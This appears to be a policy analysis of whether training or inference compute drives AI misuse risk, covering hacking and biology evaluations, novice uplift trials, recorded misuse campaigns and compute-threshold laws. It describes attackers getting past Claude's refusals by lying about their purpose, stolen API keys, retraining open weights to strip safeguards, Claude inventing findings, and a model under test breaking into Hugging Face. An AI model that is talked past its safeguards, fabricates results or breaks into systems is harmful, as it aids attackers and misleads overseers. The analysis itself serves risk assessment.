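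GLM-5.3's improvement also shows that training can make a large difference without a new round of pre-training. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, so the gain probably came from later training. Developers can also use training to limit what a model can do. Moonshot AI removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

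Someone with the weights could try to train that ability back in, which would take more money and skill than running the model for longer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, co-written by Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Smaller models such as GLM-5.3-flash and DeepSeek v4 Flash are within reach of almost anyone.

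## Studies of biological misuse

In AISI's experiments, extra tokens helped most when an agent could check its own work. A hacking agent can do that within seconds by running its code. Checking a biological result usually takes days or weeks of physical work, which more inference compute doesn't speed up. Getting the first answer right should therefore matter more in biology.

### Why slow checking matters

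Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast for legitimate research. In mathematics and program search, software can check each candidate answer at almost no cost, so methods that generate and score huge numbers of them have improved on results that had stood for decades. Biomedical tests are slow and costly, and each gives only part of the answer.

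Laboratory attempts are harder to repeat than hacking attempts. Suppose a laboratory attempt takes a week, so one person can make eight in eight weeks. If each has a 10% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 57% chance of at least one success, but if each has a 1% chance, it gives only 8%. Reaching 95% at 1% per attempt would take about 300 attempts, or nearly six years. A hacking agent could make 300 attempts in parallel for about $3,000, at the average cost AISI reported. A group could also run laboratory attempts in parallel, but it would need more people, space and materials, all of which cost money and make exposure more likely.

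The results can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as a normal part of the work. An agent that learns only that something failed has little information to help it correct its approach, even if it has many tokens left.

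A better model can reduce the number of physical tests needed. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment aimed at drug development, in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, they succeeded against 14, and 22% to 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. If every design had the same independent chance of working, a researcher would need to test 7 to 13 designs, rather than 19 to 29, for a 95% chance of at least one success. But laboratory testing still takes weeks.

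### Two trials with novices

Two trials have measured how much models from mid-2025 helped people with little biology experience. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested participants on computer-based problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Both compared people who had models and the internet with people who had only the internet.

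| | Computer trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Models | OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and others | Leading models from the same three companies |
| Success with internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with models | About 17% | 5.2% |
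| Main effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

In the computer trial, novices with models were about 3.4 times as accurate as novices without them. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of the novices with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

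The models often did better without the novices. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models averaged 25%. People who can't tell good advice from bad may therefore lose much of the benefit of using a model, and an agent that works alone would avoid that loss. On the one benchmark where models didn't help, everyone already had the key research paper, so some of the benefit on the other benchmarks may have come from help with finding information. However, errors in the instructions and some refusals by models also affected the results on the benchmark where models didn't help.

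In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with models and 5 of the 76 without completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out a useful effect. A later analysis that pooled results across tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with models were more likely to succeed.

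The upper end of that interval is well below the fivefold uplift that would have worried forecasters most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found an uplift that large. The trial supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, and simplified some of the tasks, so even a success wouldn't have shown that a novice could do the whole job alone.

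### Bad advice or a lack of practical skill

The laboratory result may have occurred because novices lacked skills that people learn only through practice, or because the models gave them bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to investigate both explanations.

In one task, participants had to work out which materials and method to use before starting any physical work. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 participants with access to models who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong ones and used them. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate in the physical part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original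 count implied.

If all 60 had started with the right materials and method and succeeded at that higher rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, wrong advice seems to explain a good part of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written requests better.

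That improvement came with new models rather than longer use of the old ones. Heavier use also wasn't clearly linked to success on the one task where Hong and colleagues tested this (odds ratio 1.39 for using more tokens per session, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). But participants chose how much to use the models, and none used more than 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, whereas AISI allows its hacking agents 50 million in a single attempt. The trial therefore measured how much a chatbot helps novices, and provides little evidence about agents with large token budgets.

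### Tests of newer models

Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to one of its organisers (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million. Most of that cost was fixed, so adding another model to a future trial would be fairly easy, but no trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Tests of newer models have mostly assessed written plans. Anthropic ran two such trials for Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the company's results, reports that plans written with the model's help contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. No participant in that trial produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

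An earlier comparison also suggests that the model matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results 2.53-fold and the smaller Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower. Neither group worked without a model, so the trial measured how much Beam would add to what people could already download, but not how much either model helped compared with having no model. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

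A written plan doesn't show whether somebody could carry it out, and trials with novices provide little evidence about a state that already has laboratories and trained staff. Zhang, who treats attackers' knowledge and money as separate factors, notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme could benefit more from a model that saves experts a few failed experiments than from one that teaches beginners the basics.

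### Longer reasoning on biology problems

No study appears to have tested the same model on dual-use biology questions at a series of token budgets, as AISI did for hacking. The closest substitute is *PhageBench* (2026), which tests how well general models interpret genomes. Most models did better when they reasoned step by step before answering than when they answered immediately, but some did worse on particular tasks. The comparison has only two settings, so it can't show where the benefit would level off.

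Agents can carry out longer computer-based projects at a cost that fits most budgets. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could repeat the data analysis from 20 published biology studies. The average attempt took 6.8 hours, used 102 million tokens and cost $43. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the required results. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 reproduced 47% and 46%, so this benchmark did not show the large gap between open and closed models found on difficult exploits.

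Using more tokens did not reliably lead to better scores. Models that used a moderate number of tokens scored best, while the worst attempts were about twice as likely as the average attempt to get stuck repeating the same failed step. But Koch and colleagues compared different models, so a given model might still have scored higher with more tokens. They also told the agents which methods to use, and an agent's ability to decide what to do next is harder to test.

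In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory projects. Each agent saw the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria in a median of 5 minutes per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% in 35 minutes. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to apply. Better training or instructions might get them to apply it, but Opus did no better than Astra despite taking half an hour longer.

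### Specialised biological models

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict the effects of changes to a sequence or propose new ones, but most can't explain laboratory work to a novice. They are therefore more useful to people who already have some expertise.

Models trained mainly on biological sequences take much less compute to train than the largest general models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for these models and 10^26 for general models. By the 6ND formula (6 × parameters × training tokens), a model with 7 billion parameters would reach the lower threshold after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. A single chip averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 69,000 hours, which would cost roughly $170,000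 at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour.

A misuser could conceivably pay to train a biological model too. A well-funded group could afford it, although it would also need suitable data and specialists. Downloading an existing model would usually be easier. Evo 2, an open-weight model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. This implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, more than 20 times the lower threshold but less than a quarter of the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's larger model.

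The order set separate thresholds for biological and general models, but agents can now combine these models. Anthropic notes that running protein-design models has usually taken computational experts days or weeks, and that a general model can do much of that work for both experts and non-experts. The general model's inference compute then makes the specialised model's abilities available to more people without increasing the training compute of either model.

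### Removing data from training

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous biology by removing the relevant data before training. The Arc Institute left the genomes of one broad class of pathogens out of Evo 2's training data, which made the model perform poorly on them. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then retrained it on some of the missing material. This restored part of the ability, though the result was weak on one prediction test, where the retrained model scored 0.6 on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

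Removing dangerous biology from the training data has lasted better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered in this way. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much retraining.

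However, retraining on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6ND formula, about as much as one 50-million-token attempt by a model with 100 billion active parameters. A determined group could therefore do far more retraining than the experiment tested, though collecting the right data might be harder than paying for the compute. Only one group has to succeed, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a single modified copy can spread to many users.

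The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when a model answers from memory. An agent that uses inference compute to search for documents and read them at length may recover some of what its developer removed, at least where the information is public.

### Whether long-running agents will change this

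The main argument that training determines biological risk concerns the quality of a model's advice, since getting an answer right the first time matters a great deal when checking it takes weeks. Wrong answers held novices back in the laboratory. Newer models avoid several of those errors, and nobody has shown that an older model would avoid them if it ran for longer.

The opposing argument is that agents will take over more of the work beyond giving advice. Models already match or exceed experts on some of the agent tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes agents working in parallel through data from millions of brain cells. Parallel inference clearly helps with that sort of search, but the search produced leads that scientists still need laboratory work to investigate. As Hall reports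 in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The evidence so far favours training, but it would be firmer if someone had tested a large token budget on these tasks. Automated laboratories could shift the balance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists models' ability to operate such laboratories among its concerns. In the earlier example, each attempt took a week. If automation cut that to a day, eight weeks would allow 56 attempts, and a 10% chance on each would raise the overall chance of success from 57% to 99.7%. An agent using such a laboratory would also have frequent results to learn from, as it does in hacking.

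## Recorded attacks and other real-world results

Real attacks involve defenders, which simulated hacking targets lack, and people who mean harm, which trials with volunteers lack. But records of real attacks rarely include a comparison group or what the attack cost. Four facts about each case help to separate the effects of training and inference: who trained the model, how the attackers got access to it, how much inference they used and what else they needed.

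### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into computer systems in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the group's accounts as it found them.

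Anthropic had paid for all the training. The group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and got past Claude's refusals by lying about who they were and why they wanted the work done.

The report describes the pace of the work but doesn't give a count of tokens or dollars. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and at the busiest times it handled several requests a second. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. In these examples, Claude worked roughly 20 to 30 minutes for each minute the operator spent.

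The inference was probably cheap for a state. AISI reported that a long attempt at a hacking task cost about $10. At that price, 100 attempts on each of 30 targets would have cost the group about $30,000. Real intrusions could easily cost several times more or less, but even $300,000 would be a small sum for an intelligence agency.

The group also needed software and people. It wrote its own program to divide the work among many copies of Claude and track the results, but most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones. People chose the targets, approved the most important steps, and checked Claude's output, because Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings. Some of the passwords it stole didn't work, and some of its important discoveries were already public. Bad passwords are easy to spot, but even with a larger token budget, the group would still need someone who knows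 what the client wants to decide whether a stolen document is worth having.

Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups with less money might now be able to attempt attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, since the company also describes the group behind it as professional and well resourced. The 2026 cases, in which some attackers were neither professional nor well resourced, are better evidence.

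### Spies, extortionists and a hacktivist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several used stolen API keys. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a paid service, which bills the key's owner.

| Attackers | Access to Claude | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
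| Russian-speaking spies | Not disclosed | Automated much of the operation | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took email from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking spies | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | Kept working while the operators were away | Targeted about 50 organisations and took data from several |
| Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Stolen keys for some of the work | Did nearly all the work in one large theft | Took the data of about 200 client organisations from one software company |
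| One French-speaking hacktivist | Stolen keys | Worked as a team under one person's direction | Took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |
| Russian-speaking extortionists | Their own access, then stolen keys | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Took keys from an AI company but failed to reach an unreleased model |

All five used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which it attributes partly to their safeguards. Stealing data from poorly protected organisations on a large scale evidently did not require the best-trained model available. Anthropic did find one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, so at least one misuser wanted to copy the abilities of a better model.

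The extortionists who attacked AI companies also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. They already had stolen keys for several developers' models, so someone else was paying for their inference. They may simply have wanted to sell access to the unreleased model. But if they wanted it for their own attacks, they expected better training to give them something that free inference on existing models did not.

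Attackers also kept using stolen keys for weeks. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks, and the hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen ones. An attacker who ran 100 ten-dollar attempts a day for three weeks would add $21,000 to the key owner's bill. Many individuals could not pay that themselves, but a large company might not notice it quickly. Higher inference prices wouldn't deter attackers who use stolen keys. According to Anthropic, stolen keys can also be resold, and they make the attacker's activity look like the owner's.

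Buyers of stolen access can't always be sure which model they are getting. One group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' real Claude logins.

Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap between state-sponsored teams and individuals. The cases are better evidence that AI can replace a team's labour than that it can replace its knowledge. The hacktivist did alone what would once have taken several skilled people, but was also able to write specialised software. Two of the Chinese-speaking spies were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. The group's AI agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. The group tested its attacks on copies of the products in its own laboratory, where failed attempts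 could not alert a victim.

How people organise their AI agents may matter more than how well they can hack. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Orchestration means dividing work among agents and tools and tracking it over days or weeks. The 2025 espionage group put some effort into building software for this, but free programs now do much of the same job. Such software lets attackers accomplish more with the same model and the same amount of inference compute.

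These cases don't show how much uplift the models provided, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without them. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks before they had AI. Some thefts were fast enough to suggest uplift. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A skilled human team might have done the same, but probably not against so many victims at once.

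In July 2026, a model under test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Nobody was using the model to do harm, so the incident is evidence of what models can do rather than of misuse.

### What it costs to find new flaws

Attackers don't publish what they spend, but Anthropic has published some of its costs for similar work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. They had free access to the model, which Anthropic otherwise restricted to about 50 organisations, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

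One search covered OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of finding a flaw that serious was therefore closer to $20,000 than to $50.

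Someone with $1,000 could have paid for about 50 of the thousand runs. Picking those at random would have given them a 5% chance of including the successful one. Starting with the most promising parts of the code, as the researchers did, could improve those odds. Many criminal groups could afford the $20,000 needed to pay for the whole search.

A second search, of the video software FFmpeg, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several important flaws, but the one that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail would be hard to use in an attack. Epoch AI, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, warns against confusing the ability to find flaws with the ability to exploit them. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not turn it into a working attack.

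These searches were well suited to repeated attempts because a checking tool could confirm almost immediately whether a flaw was real. In earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 flaws that Anthropic reported in the Firefox browser were real. Severity was harder to judge, so the company paid experts to review reports before it sent them to software developers. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviews. An attacker could skip most of that review and try the flaws that looked most promising.

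Carlini and colleagues also compared how well Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 could turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. If each model made 400 attempts at $20 each, an exploit would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.6 and $44 with Mythos Preview. An attacker using Opus 4.6 could therefore make up for the weaker model by spending about 90 times more per exploit, which would be affordable if the target were valuable. This ratio is very uncertain because Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice.

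In a harder test, the researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 parts of open-source programs and graded the results on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, the highest level. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and never went higher. One run per target can't show whether the older models would have succeeded with many more runs, but the result resembles AISI's finding that newer models can do some tasks that older ones can't do even with large budgets.

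Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. A developer that trains a model to program better may therefore also make it better at hacking, even unintentionally.

AISI also tested the model, but on simulated networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, and succeeded in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 completed 16 with the same limit of 100 million tokens. AISI wrote at the time that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, but McFadyen and colleagues later counted it among the models that had stopped improving.

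A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that it completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. That difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. The gain probably came from more training, since the two versions are otherwise the same product. AISI charts reproduced by the news site The Decoder also show that GPT-4o levelled off early on The Last Ones, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber improved steeply beyond 1 million tokens.

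Anthropic ran its searches on isolated copies of real software, and AISI used simulated networks, so neither measured the cost of a complete attack on a live target.

### Ordinary computing and the RSA record

Some attacks depend on computing that is neither training nor inference, although it can run on the same chips. A model may write or adapt a conventional program, which then carries out most of the attack without further use of AI.

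One example is a factoring record from September 2026. RSA encryption protects much of the internet's traffic, and its security depends on the difficulty of finding the two primes that were multiplied to make a very large number. Mathematicians measure progress in factoring with a published set of challenge numbers. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced the factors of one with 862 bits (binary digits), as Cook reported in *New RSA number factored* (2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

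Weis works for Anthropic, which trained Claude and owned the chips he used. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Weis used idle GPUs, the type of chip that also trains and runs AI models. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them. According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one chip working for a year). That is an average of about 1,100 chips at a time. The Japanese writer technews reports in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (2026) that the maximum was 2,048 and that Claude also managed the work across them.

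Thirty GPU-years is about 263,000 GPU-hours and would cost roughly $660,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Inference was probably a tiny part of the total compute. If adapting the software had taken 100 attempts, each using 50 million tokens and three hours of chip time, Claude would have used 300 hours, or about a thousandth of the time used for factoring.

For this kind of work, cheaper or longer inference saves programmers' time but doesn't reduce the largest expense. A ransomware group could afford a $660,000 calculation, but few individuals could. Limits on training compute or on customers' token budgets would do little to prevent such a calculation, whereas a limit on who can rent a thousand chips might stop it.

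The record also came from coordinating computing capacity rather than from a new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). It does matter for old systems, since technews relays Weis's view that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs. The 2,048-bit keys in common use are far beyond those organisations' reach. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring one by the same method would be about 35 billion times harder, which works out to about a trillion GPU-years.

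No attacker could buy that much computing, so an attack would need a better method, which models may be able to find. Newsroom America also reports that Google DeepMind's agents, under human supervision, found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems in November 2026. If a model discovers a shortcut, inference can replace a great deal of ordinary computing, and anyone who learns the shortcut benefits without running the model.

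The criminal campaigns also used ordinary computing. One ShinyHunters affiliate used ten cloud servers to examine 1.8 million mobile apps with conventional software. Ten servers cost little, so that expense would hardly have limited anyone.

### What the records leave out

Anthropic disclosed all of these state and criminal campaigns, and it sees only what people do with Claude, so its logs can leave out part of an operation. For example, the hacktivist had agents compare findings from different AI models, so Claude may have accounted for only a fraction of the total inference. Anthropic says that in July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of part of the Russian-speaking group's campaign, which gives that case some outside support.

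Anthropic also has an interest in how the cases look. Disclosing a case shows that its safeguards caught somebody, and the company used the 2025 case to argue that defenders should adopt AI. The accounts may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check most of the details. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it found, so readers can't infer from them how common such campaigns are or what a typical misuser achieves.

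Anthropic's records omit attackers it failed to detect. Several of the known groups made obvious mistakes, and more careful ones may have escaped notice. The company has also updated its detection to look for the behaviour that distinguished high-risk actors among the 832 banned accounts, so actors who orchestrate many agents will probably make up a larger share of future records even if they become no more common.

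The largest gap in the record concerns open-weight models, because no company can log what people do with their own copies. Victims and investigators may find traces of an attack without learning which model the attacker used, if any. These campaigns all used a closed model, but this reflects who was able to observe them and is not evidence that attackers prefer closed models.

Cost figures would be easier to supply. Anthropic describes these campaigns mostly by their duration, speed and number of targets, but it bills customers by the token, so it presumably knows how many tokens each banned account used. If it published those totals alongside the number of successful break-ins, researchers could calculate the inference cost per success against real, defended targets. They could also compare what attackers spend with the $10 attempts in AISI's tests.

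## Laws triggered by training compute

Several governments regulate AI models according to how much compute developers used to train them. These laws impose duties on developers rather than on people who misuse models, so the laws can reduce misuse only by changing how developers test, protect and release their models.

| Law | Training compute that triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
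| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological models) | Revoked in January 2025 |

Training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million, and training with 10^26 FLOP about $170 million, at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for biological models. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

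### What counts in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

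The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, though they don't bind the courts. Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including inference during training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible.

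This rule can change a model's legal status. The earlier example model, with 100 billion active parameters, took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Suppose its developer also has it make 110,000 practice attempts of 50 million tokens each to produce data for further training. That adds 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and takes the total past 10^25. If customers had the model make the same attempts after release, the total wouldn't change.

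Developers don't have to count the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training auxiliary models that only score outputs. They can also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation. A developer could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, distil it into a small one, and count only the small model's training and the generation of its data. The small model might stay below the threshold even if it inherited dangerous abilities.

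The count is also approximate, because the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. By the usual formula, pre-training DeepSeek's larger V4 model took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, only 3% below the threshold. Post-training would add to that, but the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's specialist models might not count, because the final model was distilled from them.

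People who modify someone else's model rarely take on a developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $5 million of chip time. Retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards takes far less compute.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

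### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (*California SB 53*, 2025, full text in the legal database AGORA). It doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is less clear than in Europe whether developers must count long runs that generate such data for training.

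Every developer of such a model, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents and must publish basic information when it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits which misuse it covers. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon qualifies, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, so a similar attack might fall outside the definition even if it caused enormous damage.

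Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, their changes included raising the revenue test from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. According to the law's findings, smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and more legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

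New York narrowed its law in a similar way. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that administers the law.

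According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amendments removed this provision, which mattered for misuse, and the final version covers a distilled model only if its own training passes 10^26 FLOP. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

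Both state laws could face court challenges. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes a White House order that calls on the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. As of 10 November, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed 1 January 2027 as the date New York's law takes effect.

### Whether the laws ignore inference

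In *Beyond Training*, a survey of possible controls on inference, Ansari (2026) says that the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging voluntary code don't address inference. Ord, however, writes that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to account for it. Ansari is right that inference after release doesn't trigger the laws, but once training compute has triggered the European rules, they do impose the requirement Ord describes.

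The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it must deal with inference in several ways:

- They must test models with strong methods for bringing out their abilities, such as "adapting test-time compute" (another term for inference compute), and at least match what the relevant misusers could do.
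- They must give testers enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs.
- They must update their risk report if a change such as an "increase in inference compute" materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable.

Ansari also states that no regime attaches an obligation to inference, which is too strong for companies that have signed the Code. Companies that haven't signed may show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act, so Ord's "requires" is too strong for them.

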